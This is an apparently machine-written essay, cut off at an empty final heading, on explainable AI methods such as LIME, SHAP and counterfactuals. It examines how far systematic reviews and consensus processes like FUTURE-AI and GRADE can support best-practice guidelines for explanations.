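# Best-Practice Guidelines for Explainable AI and the Evidence Behind Them

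## What explanation methods do and how reviews become guidelines

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that aims to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. It deals mostly with models that learn from data, such as neural networks, because a trained network can contain millions of numerical settings and nobody can tell how it reached a decision by reading them. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason in a formal language people could follow. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004. Interest rose sharply in the late 2010s, after the US defence research agency DARPA took up the subject and the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. By early 2021, Schwalbe and Finzel had more than 70 surveys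 of the field to review.

Surveys of this kind often end in advice to practitioners, and expert panels, regulators and standards bodies have added guidelines. The value of this advice depends partly on what the explanation methods produce and partly on how its writers turned studies into recommendations.

### Target, method and output

In this literature, "explanation" can mean either a procedure or its output. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two from each other and from the explanation target, which is the exact thing to be explained. For example, when a neural network labels a photograph "bird", the target is that one classification. The explanation method might be Grad-CAM, an algorithm that finds the image regions that mattered most for a label, and its output is a heatmap laid over the photograph.

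If the heatmap highlights the branch and not the bird, the network may have relied on the branch, which would be a flaw in the model, or it may have relied on the bird, in which case the heatmap is wrong. Nobody can tell which by looking at the picture. A heatmap centred on the bird is no more reliable, since a bad explanation method can produce a sensible-looking picture of a bad model.

Targets also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as a refused loan application, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Sometimes the real target is a pattern in the data. Even a perfect account of the model may miss that pattern, because the model may have learned it badly or not at all.

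### The main families of methods

Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that people apply them to an already trained model that is not readable in itself. The best-known family, feature attribution, gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. If a model predicts that a patient has the flu, the scores might show that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

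That example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME starts from one input, say a message posted to an online newsgroup. The program makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the words to the model's answers, counting copies close to the original more heavily and allowing only a handful of words to carry any weight. Those weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model *g* that solves

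$$\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the original model, π_x is the closeness of each copy to the input *x*, 𝓛 is the error *g* makes in imitating *f* near *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on data it had not seen. The high-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A developer who saw the scores would know not to trust the 94% accuracy figure. The method's inventors also point out that it cannot explain some predictions. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a list of important image patches cannot express that reason.

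SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, rests on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation begins with the model's average prediction and reveals the features of the case one at a time, recording how far each moves the prediction. The order matters, so SHAP averages over all orders. Imagine a lender's model that predicts a 10% chance of default on average and 50% for one applicant. Revealing income first moves the figure from 10% to 30%, and debt then takes it to 50%. Revealing debt first moves it from 10% to 20%, and income does the rest. Income contributed 20 points in one order and 30 in the other, so its score is 25. Debt gets 15, and the two scores add up to the 40 points that needed explaining. In general the score of feature *i* is

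$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v(S)* is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores has three properties at once: the scores sum to the prediction, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. But the proof applies only once the analyst has decided what it means for a feature to be unknown. Exact calculation also takes so much computation that software usually approximates the scores, often by assuming that features are independent. LIME's standard settings do not produce these scores, so the two methods can give different explanations for the same prediction.

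Counterfactual explanations state what would have had to be different for a model's output to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who is denied a loan with an income of £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The explanation does not describe the model's internal logic, which is part of its appeal to companies that want to keep their models secret. Any one of many changes would usually have altered a given decision. Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest change ideal in principle, but add that several varied ones may be more useful because people can change some facts about themselves and not others.

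Other methods explain a model's output by showing examples. A doctor might see the three earlier scans that a model treats as most similar to a new one. Data attribution, a closely related method, identifies the training examples that most influenced an output.

Concept-based methods test whether a model uses an idea that people would recognise, for instance whether stripes raise an image classifier's score for "zebra". Research on internal components aims to identify which parts of a network carry out a computation and how, for instance which units in a language model keep track of an open quotation mark. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many simpler features, fall under both approaches. Some people also treat a language model's own written reasoning as an explanation.

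An interpretable model needs no separate explanation method, because a person can follow its decision logic directly. For example, when a decision tree sorts patients by three yes-or-no questions, the explanation target is the whole rule. Larger models are harder to follow this way. A person can easily read a weighted sum with five inputs but can't make sense of one with a thousand.

Research on these families doesn't match their use in practice. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 XAI papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanation was the topic of 31% of the papers, and feature attribution of 18%. But in its survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 70.6% reported using feature attribution. The survey is small and its respondents may not be typical, but the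 gap is wide enough to suggest that guidelines based on the newest papers could offer little help with the tools people use.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and levels of evaluation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Earlier papers had often conflated the two. A text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible explanations that may not be faithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

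They therefore argue that people cannot confirm an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need an explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning. Although artificial, the case shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate evidence.

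Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning and compare an explanation with it. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be strictly faithful, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

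Most XAI reviews sort the evidence by a scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanations. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that laypeople can do, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants, only a metric that researchers treat as a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains.

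Evaluating explanations with formulas costs much less than testing them on real tasks, but the evidence is also much less direct. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard metrics as most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation. The 41 groups of metrics in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues all belong to the functional level, so their practical value depends on separate evidence linking them to human results. But if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, even an excellent trial with doctors would not establish whether the explanations are faithful.

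### From reviews to guidelines

Medicine has the most developed procedures for turning research into recommendations, and XAI reviewers have borrowed several of them. These procedures start with a literature review. In a narrative review, the author chooses which studies to discuss and need not say how. In a systematic review, the reviewers state their question, search method and inclusion rules, and record which studies they kept and discarded. In medicine, two people usually select the studies independently, and the reviewers assess each study's risk of bias.

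Many systematic reviews follow PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a checklist of what a review must report. Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) published the current version in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*. According to the companion paper, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, this detail is meant to let readers assess how trustworthy and applicable the findings are. A review can report every item and still rest on weak studies, so compliance does not prove quality.

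Disclosing how a review selected its sources is still useful. Schwalbe and Finzel report that they scanned the titles of the first 300 Google Scholar results for each search, read the promising abstracts, followed up references, and then described in detail more than 50 surveys that were highly cited or of general interest. Readers can therefore see that popularity influenced the selection. That does little harm in a map of concepts, which is what Schwalbe and Finzel wanted to produce, but it would be a serious defect in a review of which methods work.

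Tustumi, Calthorpe and colleagues (2026), writing for surgeons in *Reviews, expert opinions, consensus statements, position papers, protocols, and evidence-based guidelines*, say that to become a guideline, even a systematic review needs a structured judgement about benefits, harms and feasibility, and an explicit aim of informing practice. In the German classification they describe, S1 documents rest on expert opinion alone. S2k documents have a formal consensus but no systematic review of evidence, S2e documents have a systematic review but no formal consensus, and only S3 guidelines have both.

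The usual route to formal consensus is a Delphi process. *Z-drug abuse and dependence*, a Brazilian guideline on a class of sleeping pills, lists its core principles as anonymous participation, repeated rounds of voting, controlled feedback between rounds and statistical pooling of the answers. Experts rate a set of statements, see a summary of the group's votes, and may then revise their ratings. Anonymity is meant to stop senior or forceful members from swaying the rest. The organisers set the threshold for agreement. In *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians*, a panel had to endorse an item by at least 75% in two consecutive ratings, and the organisers cancelled the remaining rounds once the panel had done so. FUTURE-AI, a guideline for AI in healthcare, used a version of the method.

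Consensus studies have their own reporting checklist, ACCORD. As reproduced in *Improving the Transparency and Replicability of Consensus Methods*, it requires authors to name the consensus method in the title and explain why they chose a consensus exercise over other approaches. As with PRISMA, authors can follow ACCORD fully and still reach a bad recommendation.

### Certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation

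Medicine has been most careful about the last step, turning evidence into advice. Many guideline bodies use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which requires separate ratings for the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. According to *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low, and a recommendation can be strong or conditional, which some guidelines call weak.

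*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Schünemann, Fretheim and Oxman, 2006), a background review for the World Health Organization, explains why guidelines should rate the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. For example, good randomised trials showed that taking anticoagulant pills for more than a year lowers the risk of another blood clot in patients whose first clot had no obvious cause. The evidence was of high quality, but the recommendation to treat everyone was weak. The drugs can cause bleeding, require regular monitoring and cost money, so patients who understand the same facts will reasonably make different choices. The strength of a recommendation therefore depends on whether the result of following it is worth having, as well as on how certain that result is.

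Strong recommendations can also rest on low-certainty evidence. *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, a guideline from the Brazilian Society of Anesthesiology, allows this as an exception where, for example, the benefit is clear and the risk minimal, or where no safe alternative exists. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) say in *Core GRADE 7* that low certainty should lead to a conditional recommendation in all but special circumstances.

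In the version that Schünemann and colleagues describe, a panel rates the certainty of evidence by starting at "high" for randomised trials and "low" for observational studies. It then lowers the rating for flaws such as poor study quality, inconsistent results, sparse data or indirectness, and raises it for strengths such as a very strong effect. Indirectness is the most relevant of these flaws to XAI. An experiment in which laypeople guess a model's output is indirect evidence about doctors who make diagnoses, and a score from a formula is even more indirect.

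GRADE also has little evidence behind it. In 2006 Schünemann and colleagues found no published study that compared graded recommendations with ungraded ones, and they reported an unresolved disagreement over whether the system suits questions outside clinical medicine. The main argument for GRADE is that judgements are easier to check when panels write them down separately. That argument seems sound and is not specific to medicine.

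Methodologists disagree about whether guideline panels should treat expert opinion as evidence. Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, another review in the same WHO series, advise against it. They reason that an opinion mixes facts, interpretation and conclusions, so a panel should extract the facts and appraise those. However, *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines*, a study of methods manuals from 98 scientific societies, found that "expert opinion" in practice often includes weak or inconclusive studies, and others have argued that all evidence needs interpretation.

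When 90% of a panel endorses a practice, that figure measures only the panel's agreement. If the members have all read the same inconclusive papers or share a mistaken belief, further rounds will only increase their agreement, and Tustumi and colleagues warn that a different panel might reach a different result. Only a study of radiologists can establish whether showing them heatmaps reduces their errors.

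### Four positions on XAI guidelines

Experts disagree about what guidelines the literature can support. The most confident think systematic reviews have already found enough agreement about what makes an explanation good, and how to test it, to support general guidelines for the whole field. Others think a guideline can hold only for a stated user and purpose, so advice on explanations for radiologists would not carry over to loan applicants. A third group, including Moshkovitz and colleagues, thinks researchers must first define what an explanation is for and what would count as success, so general advice on choosing methods is premature. The most sceptical would not rely on post-hoc explanations and would instead work on interpretable models or test the outcomes of AI systems directly.

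## The case that reviews already support general guidelines

Supporters of issuing general guidelines now point first to the size of the literature. Reviewers have catalogued more than 400 metrics for scoring explanations, and one search for XAI reviews published between 2018 and 2022 found 227 that met the inclusion standards. These reviews often give similar advice, such as finding out who needs an explanation before choosing how to produce it. Supporters take this similarity as a sign that the field has learned something. They can add that practitioners need help now. A bank that must explain refused loans this year will pick some explanation method whether or not researchers have settled their disagreements, and it will probably choose better with imperfect advice than with none.

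The strength of this argument depends on where the reviews' advice came from. A recommendation that reviewers derived from hundreds of studies deserves more weight than one they took from a single earlier document, but readers often can't tell from the wording which kind they are reading.

### Early claims

Demand for explainability was already strong by 2019. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a review of about 400 publications by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), cites a study of 32 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other bodies, 28 of which included explainability. The researchers argued that calling a system explainable requires specifying the audience, because details that make a model clear to an engineer may mean nothing to a patient.

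They also set out four steps for building explainable systems. First, a team works out what the system is for, how complex an explanation its audience needs and how well existing technology does the job. Second, it favors a standard interpretable model where the risks, data and task allow. Third, if it instead chooses a black-box model, whose workings people cannot follow, it checks whether explanation methods can offset the risks to fairness and safety, and it writes a plan with a timetable and assigned responsibilities. Fourth, it considers what the people receiving the explanations can understand.

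This is sensible advice, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues took the steps from one document, David Leslie's 2019 guide *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, rather than from the 400 publications. They also cited an essay by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in support of the second step. The guidelines are therefore nearly independent of the survey of methods, though readers who find them near the end of a long review may assume that the reviewed studies support them.

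Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that researchers had produced enough material to build "a generally applicable framework for XAI", agreeing with a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada. They gathered about 350 articles, starting from the first ten pages of Google Scholar results and then following references until they found nothing new. They wanted the framework to be flexible enough for different fields and users, and hoped it would guide new work so that researchers would stop inventing isolated methods.

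Yet Vilone and Longo also reported that scholars had not agreed on what an explanation is, or on which properties make one effective for non-experts. The two statements are compatible if a framework is only a shared way of organising the work, as the one they sketch is. Developers would first decide what users will see, then build the model, preferably by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and evaluate the result with designers and users. The plan is plausible, but they did not test whether teams that follow it produce better explanations than teams that don't.

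### How the VXAI review turned papers into advice

Supporters of general guidelines have a much better example in the VXAI review, which Dembinsky and colleagues published in January 2026. ("VXAI" is their abbreviation for the evaluation of XAI.) They tried to catalogue every metric that scores explanations without human participants. They searched three databases for earlier reviews and used those to find the original papers, because an ordinary keyword search would have failed. Google Scholar returns over 200,000 results for "XAI", and researchers usually introduce a new metric inside a paper about a new explanation method, without a shared vocabulary.

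The final set contained 362 publications. Only six came from the 673 distinct records that the databases produced. Another 39 came from a less formal search that included the reviewers' own collections and colleagues' suggestions, and the remaining 317 came from following references. Towards the end, most of the new papers that proposed no metric of their own cited work the reviewers already had, which suggests that the reviewers had found most of what they could by following references.

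The review included only papers that introduced a new metric or a variant of one. At the full-text stage, the reviewers excluded 204 papers that discussed or applied such metrics without proposing any. This rule suits a catalogue and kept the task manageable. But it probably also removed many papers that could show how a metric performs when someone other than its inventor uses it, which matters a great deal for anyone who wants to base guidelines on the review.

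The 362 publications contained more than 400 metrics, many of which differed only in a setting or a dataset. The reviewers merged metrics that measured the same thing in a similar way and dropped four groups that they considered flawed or irrelevant, which left 41. They then classified each group along three dimensions. The first is the property that the metric tries to measure, and they list seven of these "desiderata":

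- Parsimony: the explanation is short.
- Plausibility: it fits what people expect.
- Coverage: the method can produce an explanation for every case.
- Fidelity: the explanation is faithful to the model.
- Continuity: similar cases receive similar explanations.
- Consistency: repeating the method on the same case gives the same explanation.
- Efficiency: the method is quick and works with many kinds of model.

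The second dimension is the type of explanation: feature attributions, concepts, examples (including counterfactuals), simpler models that imitate the original, or text. The third is how much the metric interferes with the system. At the lowest of five levels, the evaluator examines only the explanation and the input. Higher levels involve observing the model, altering its inputs, or altering the model, and the highest requires specially prepared data or models.

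A team with a finished bird classifier might want to check its heatmaps. Heatmaps are feature attributions, to which 25 of the 41 groups apply. The team cares most about faithfulness and cannot retrain the model, so it rules out metrics that require altering it. One remaining option is to blank out the regions that the heatmap ranks highest and record how far the model's score for "bird" falls. A large fall suggests that the model relied on those regions. The team must still decide whether to replace them with black, blur or random noise, which can change the result.

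The review by Dembinsky and colleagues gives similar practical guidance. It advises practitioners to use metrics instead of a few attractive examples, to select the properties that matter for their goal, and to put faithfulness first when in doubt. It also recommends using several complementary metrics, each run with several reasonable settings, and comparing the results with those for random or naive explanations. This comparison is especially useful because it needs no agreed pass mark. If blanking out random regions lowers the "bird" score as much as blanking out the highlighted ones, either the heatmap or the test is faulty.

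The reviewers do not recommend any explanation method over another or name a standard set of metrics. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score, and researchers have not agreed on how to combine several scores into one. The reviewers ran no experiments to see when metrics agree. They describe comprehensive guidelines for choosing among metrics as an open research topic.

Taxonomies in general have this limit. The bird team can use the classification to find metrics that apply to a heatmap, but not to learn which of them predict a useful outcome, such as developers catching more flaws in the model.

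Dembinsky and colleagues put the seven properties in a rough order, though they add that the order depends on the use. Faithfulness comes first, because an explanation that need not be correct could contain anything. Consistency and continuity follow, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. The reviewers also show why no single property is enough. A heatmap that highlights the entire image leaves nothing out but is uninformative, and a method that names the same concept for every input is brief and perfectly consistent but useless. These are good arguments, but they rest on logic rather than on evidence from the 362 papers reviewed.

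### Twelve properties or seven

Nauta and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a longer list in an earlier systematic review. Their Co-12 properties fall into three groups:

- Content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity (whether the explanation shows why the model did not give some other answer) and covariate complexity (how complicated the features in the explanation are).
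- Presentation: compactness, composition (how well the explanation is organised) and confidence (whether it includes information about probability).
- User: context (how relevant the explanation is to this user), coherence (whether it fits what the user already knows) and controllability (whether the user can interact with it).

Dembinsky and colleagues kept eight of the twelve properties and merged them into five. For example, they combined correctness and completeness into fidelity because evaluators can hardly test one without the other. They added coverage and efficiency, and dropped composition, confidence, context and controllability, which all concern presentation or the user. This was reasonable because they wanted properties of the explanation itself that a formula could measure without asking anyone. But a company that used the resulting seven properties to define a good explanation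 would have little guidance on whether an explanation suits the particular person reading it.

Two careful systematic reviews can produce different standards because their authors chose to count different things. A supporter of guidelines could reply that the overlap is more impressive than the differences, which is partly right, since both lists include faithfulness, brevity and stability in some form.

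However, shared terms can hide disagreement. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, compared several earlier lists and found the same names used for different ideas. For example, "completeness" refers in one list to how many data points an explanation covers and in another to how much of the model's behaviour the explanation describes. In the Co-12 list, "consistency" includes the demand that two models with the same predictions receive the same explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues reject that demand because two models can reach the same answer by different reasoning. A panel with members from both sides could agree unanimously that "explanations should be consistent" and still test for different things.

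Velmurugan and colleagues dealt with this by considering only post-hoc explanations of single outputs from models trained on tabular data, such as student records or loan files. Earlier work had shown that evaluation results for such data could change with the settings of the test, so they did not assume that procedures developed for images would also work for tables. They kept 65 papers from 11,884 search results and drew from them 20 criteria, with guidance on when and how to check each one. This is evidence that a review can produce usable guidelines, but weaker evidence that it can produce general ones, since the reviewers thought they had to give up generality to make theirs usable.

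### Advice by stage of development

*XAIR* (2023), a review of reviews, comes closest to a manual for practitioners. Its search for reviews and surveys from 2018 to 2022 produced 1,327 results, which two rounds of screening reduced to 227. It organizes its advice by the five usual stages of a software project: requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and deployment.

At the requirements stage, the team settles what it needs to explain, to whom and in what form. A manager may want to know what would change the outcome, and an engineer which inputs matter most. The setting also imposes limits. For example, a picture on a screen could distract a driver. The team should decide in advance what the system will do when it cannot produce an explanation. *XAIR* also suggests asking whether the project needs explanations of single predictions, or whether good documentation of the data and the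 model would be enough.

The design stage covers the choice of explanation method and the interface that presents its results. *XAIR* notes, for example, that methods that repeatedly shuffle each feature's values may take too long on large datasets, and that correlated features can distort their results. For evaluation, it recommends starting with automatic metrics to narrow the options with little effort, then testing with laypeople, and finally with experts in the setting where they will use the system.

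Of the 227 reviews, 44% dealt mainly with the design of explanation methods, and hardly any addressed deployment. *XAIR* was meant to help practitioners build XAI applications, but it reports that accounts of real ones are rare in the technical literature and concludes that this makes it "unfeasible" to deduce design guidelines. This gap doesn't undermine the advice to ask who the users are, but it means the 227 reviews contained little information about what happened to teams that followed it.

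### Which recommendations recur

The table compares six common recommendations across the four reviews that offer advice for the field as a whole.

| Recommendation | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Vilone and Longo | *XAIR* | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the user and purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part: start from the goal |
| Prefer an interpretable model where it suffices | Yes | In part: combine approaches to get accurate, interpretable models | Only if no trained model exists yet | Tentatively, if accuracy is comparable |
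| Check faithfulness | Not among the four steps | Not as a separate step | Yes | Yes, as the first priority |
| Use more than one method | No | No | Yes: several explanation methods | In part: several metrics |
| Test with users | In part: involve the audience | Yes | Yes: laypeople, then experts | Outside the review's scope, though metrics cannot replace it |
| Document limits | In part: write an action plan | No | Yes, from the planning stage | No |

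All four reviews recommend, in some form, starting from the purpose and preferring an interpretable model. The other four recommendations recur less often than a quick reading of the literature would suggest, and some of the apparent agreement disappears on closer reading.

Reviews disagree, for example, about when to prefer interpretable models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues recommend a black-box model only when its greater power fits the problem best. *XAIR* favours post-hoc explanations whenever a trained model already exists, because the organisation has already spent time and money on it. Many organisations that need advice will already have such a model. A hospital with a working neural network should consider replacing it according to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, but should keep it and add explanations according to *XAIR*.

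The advice to check faithfulness also means different things in different reviews. Dembinsky and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's reasoning. In its section on evaluation, *XAIR* defines faithfulness as a match between the importance an explanation gives to features and their importance in the real world. If a model wrongly relies on the branch to recognise the bird, a heatmap of the branch is faithful by the first definition but not by the second. The test that *XAIR* then describes, which removes important features and measures the drop in the model's accuracy, fits the first definition better.

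The guideline "test with users" does not specify what the test should measure. Vilone and Longo say that explanations should help people understand correctly how the model works and trust its outputs. These aims conflict whenever the output is wrong. If the test measured trust, a persuasive explanation of a bad prediction would score higher than one that exposed the mistake.

### Whether repetition counts as evidence

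The agreement among XAI reviews is weaker evidence than the strong evidence that separate experiments with the same conclusion would provide. It is still better evidence than reviews that all repeat one essay, which would add very little to that essay. In several cases, the XAI reviews' common source is easy to find.

Dembinsky and colleagues cite Rudin when they mention the preference for interpretable models in high-stakes settings, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had used Rudin's essay for the same advice seven years earlier. The sequence of tests in *XAIR* follows the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, which also appear in the VXAI review. Vilone and Longo say they agree with Adadi and Berrada about a general framework. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 review of challenges raised in other papers, Saeed and Omlin repeat the call for generic frameworks and credit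 it to a single earlier survey.

Reviewers are supposed to cite earlier work, so none of this is improper, but it does mean that the reviews should not be counted as independent evidence. The VXAI review's search method adds to the problem. The reviewers started from earlier reviews and followed their references backwards, which made them more likely to find papers that other people had already noticed. They did not look for later papers that cited the ones they had found. Their informal search only partly offset this.

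Popularity is a poor guide to quality even among original papers. Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications that proposed ways to measure the size of an explanation, on the assumption that people understand shorter explanations more easily. They advise practitioners that brevity is often the most practical consideration for making an explanation accessible. But Vilone and Longo had already described a user study in which people found some larger models easier to comprehend than some smaller ones, because the larger models contained more relevant information. One study doesn't show that brevity is generally bad, but it does show that an assumption shared by 51 proposals can fail in some cases.

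The largest group of metrics, with 119 references, raises a similar doubt. These metrics compare explanations with a supposedly correct answer, which in some versions comes from people who mark the parts of an input that ought to matter, such as the outline of the bird. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such a score tends to measure plausibility. If the model relied on the branch, an accurate heatmap would score badly. They also say the reference counts reflect original proposals, not how much other researchers use a metric, so the counts are a limited measure even of popularity.

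Even if repetition across papers could settle the matter, it would not clearly favour the supporters of guidelines. Saeed and Omlin sorted 58 papers by the challenges they raised. The most common challenge, raised in 23 papers, was the need for more formalism, including agreed definitions and rigorous ways to evaluate explanations.

### Advice about process

Defenders of general guidelines can reasonably answer much of this by conceding that the literature doesn't show which explanation method is best and saying that their guidelines never depended on it. Advising a bank to use SHAP instead of LIME would require evidence that SHAP works better for banks, but much less evidence is needed to advise it to write down who will read the explanations and what those people need to decide. This step takes an afternoon, it is hard to see how it could do harm, and a team that skips it may produce an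 explanation that nobody can use. Guideline panels in medicine similarly issue strong recommendations on weak evidence when the benefit is clear and the risk minimal.

On this view, the lack of a ranking also matters less than it first appears to, because a comparison with random explanations can expose a useless heatmap even if nobody knows which heatmap method is best. Faithfulness is worth checking because an explanation of a model has to be about that model. More experiments might show how to check it, but they aren't needed to justify checking it.

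The reply is weaker for recommendations with larger drawbacks. Testing with specialists takes up their time, and replacing a working neural network with an interpretable model may reduce accuracy. Different explanation methods may contradict each other, and someone then has to decide which to believe. *XAIR* recommends combining methods but says that researchers have not studied how to combine them successfully. For these recommendations, a practitioner needs to know how large the benefit is and in which settings it appears, and the reviews contain few measurements of either.

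Advice that is easy to follow can also be too vague to help. "Start from the user" does not settle whether the bank should show a refused applicant a list of important features or a counterfactual explanation. The bank could follow every process recommendation in the table and still have little guidance on that choice. The reviews therefore support a short list of questions to ask and basic checks to run, most of which are based more on common sense than on the hundreds of papers reviewed.

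## The case that guidelines hold only for a stated user and purpose

Supporters of the second position would say that the bank cannot choose an explanation because "explain refused loans" is still too broad a task. For applicants who want to qualify next time, a counterfactual explanation is a natural choice and a list of important features is a poor one. For engineers who want to find faults in the model, the list is probably better. On this view, experts disagree about explanation methods largely because they have different users in mind, and they would agree much more often if they first specified the user, the task and how serious a mistake would be.

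Medicine is a good test of this claim because the users are easy to identify, mistakes can be serious, and doctors have long experience of writing guidelines. An explanation is also likely to suit some medical purposes and not others. According to *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025), explanation methods can help describe how a model works but are limited in showing cause and effect in the body, which is what many patients and doctors want to know. For example, a model might predict a high risk of death for people who take many medicines, because sicker people take more of them. A feature attribution that ranks "number of medicines" first would be accurate and useful to a developer, but a patient who read it as advice and stopped taking the medicines could be seriously harmed.

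### How FUTURE-AI reached agreement

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt at a medical consensus. The guideline covers fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability in healthcare AI, and came out of a two-year Delphi process that by its end included 117 experts from 50 countries.

Six working groups of three experts from five European projects on medical imaging wrote the first drafts. After they removed overlaps, they had 55 recommendations. The consortium then grew to 72 members, who rated each draft on a five-point scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". The organisers kept drafts with more than 90% agreement, discarded those that drew a lot of criticism and merged others, which left 22. They also listed 16 points of contention, such as whether to evaluate a tool at several hospitals or only where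 it will be used.

In the third round, the organisers widened the scope from medical imaging to all of healthcare, and the list grew to 30 recommendations. Members then graded each one as "recommended" or "highly recommended", once for research prototypes and once for tools intended for patients. Another 44 outside experts commented. Where they did not clearly agree, it was mainly because the wording was unclear or misunderstood. Members dealt with the remaining disputes in four online meetings in June 2023. For example, they considered a proposal that third parties should run the clinical evaluations and judged it impractical at scale. In the final vote, every recommendation passed with less than 5% disagreement, most of it about the grades.

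FUTURE-AI's panel was unusually broad and put a lot of work into the wording. But the final voters were members of the consortium, including the 72 who had shaped the text from the second round on, and people with deep objections to the project were probably less likely to join or stay. The working groups reviewed the literature, but the two grades came from members' judgement, not from the separate rating of the certainty of evidence that GRADE requires. In the German guideline classification, FUTURE-AI would probably count as S2k, a formal consensus without a systematic review of the evidence.

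The most criticized drafts in the second round were mainly those that named specific methods. Lekadir and colleagues report this for the guideline as a whole, so it is unclear how many of the discarded drafts concerned explanations. They argue that development teams should choose their own techniques because no single approach would fit every use and some recommendations have no standard yet. The published guideline names specific methods only as examples, such as heatmaps for clinicians and feature importance for patients.

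### What FUTURE-AI recommends about explanations

Only two of the 30 recommendations concern explainability. The first, highly recommended at both stages, is to work out with end users and specialists whether the tool needs explanations. In the guideline's example, explanations are critical for software that makes a diagnosis but unnecessary for software that marks out regions of a scan. If explanations are necessary, the team should decide whether to explain the whole model or single outputs, pick a suitable approach, and anticipate problems such as doctors relying too heavily on the AI.

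The second recommendation is to evaluate the explanations, first by using metrics to check that they are correct, and then by testing with end users how they affect satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance. Teams should also check whether small amounts of noise in the input change the explanations, and whether the explanations make users unreasonably confident.

This evaluation is only "recommended", even for tools that will be used on patients. Just three other recommendations are graded this low at that stage: collecting information about patients' attributes, using community standards, and investigating social and environmental issues. A hospital could therefore adopt every highly recommended practice and still show its doctors explanations that nobody had tested with doctors.

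Two arguments could justify the lower grade. The first is that some tools need no explanations, so testing explanations cannot be a universal requirement. But the panel could have highly recommended user tests just for tools that offer explanations. The second is that the guideline also highly recommends evaluating the clinical usefulness and safety of the whole tool, including any explanations it displays. But such a study would not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions. If the right explanation depends on the user, testing with those users should be the least optional step in a guideline.

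### Agreeing on what makes an explanation good

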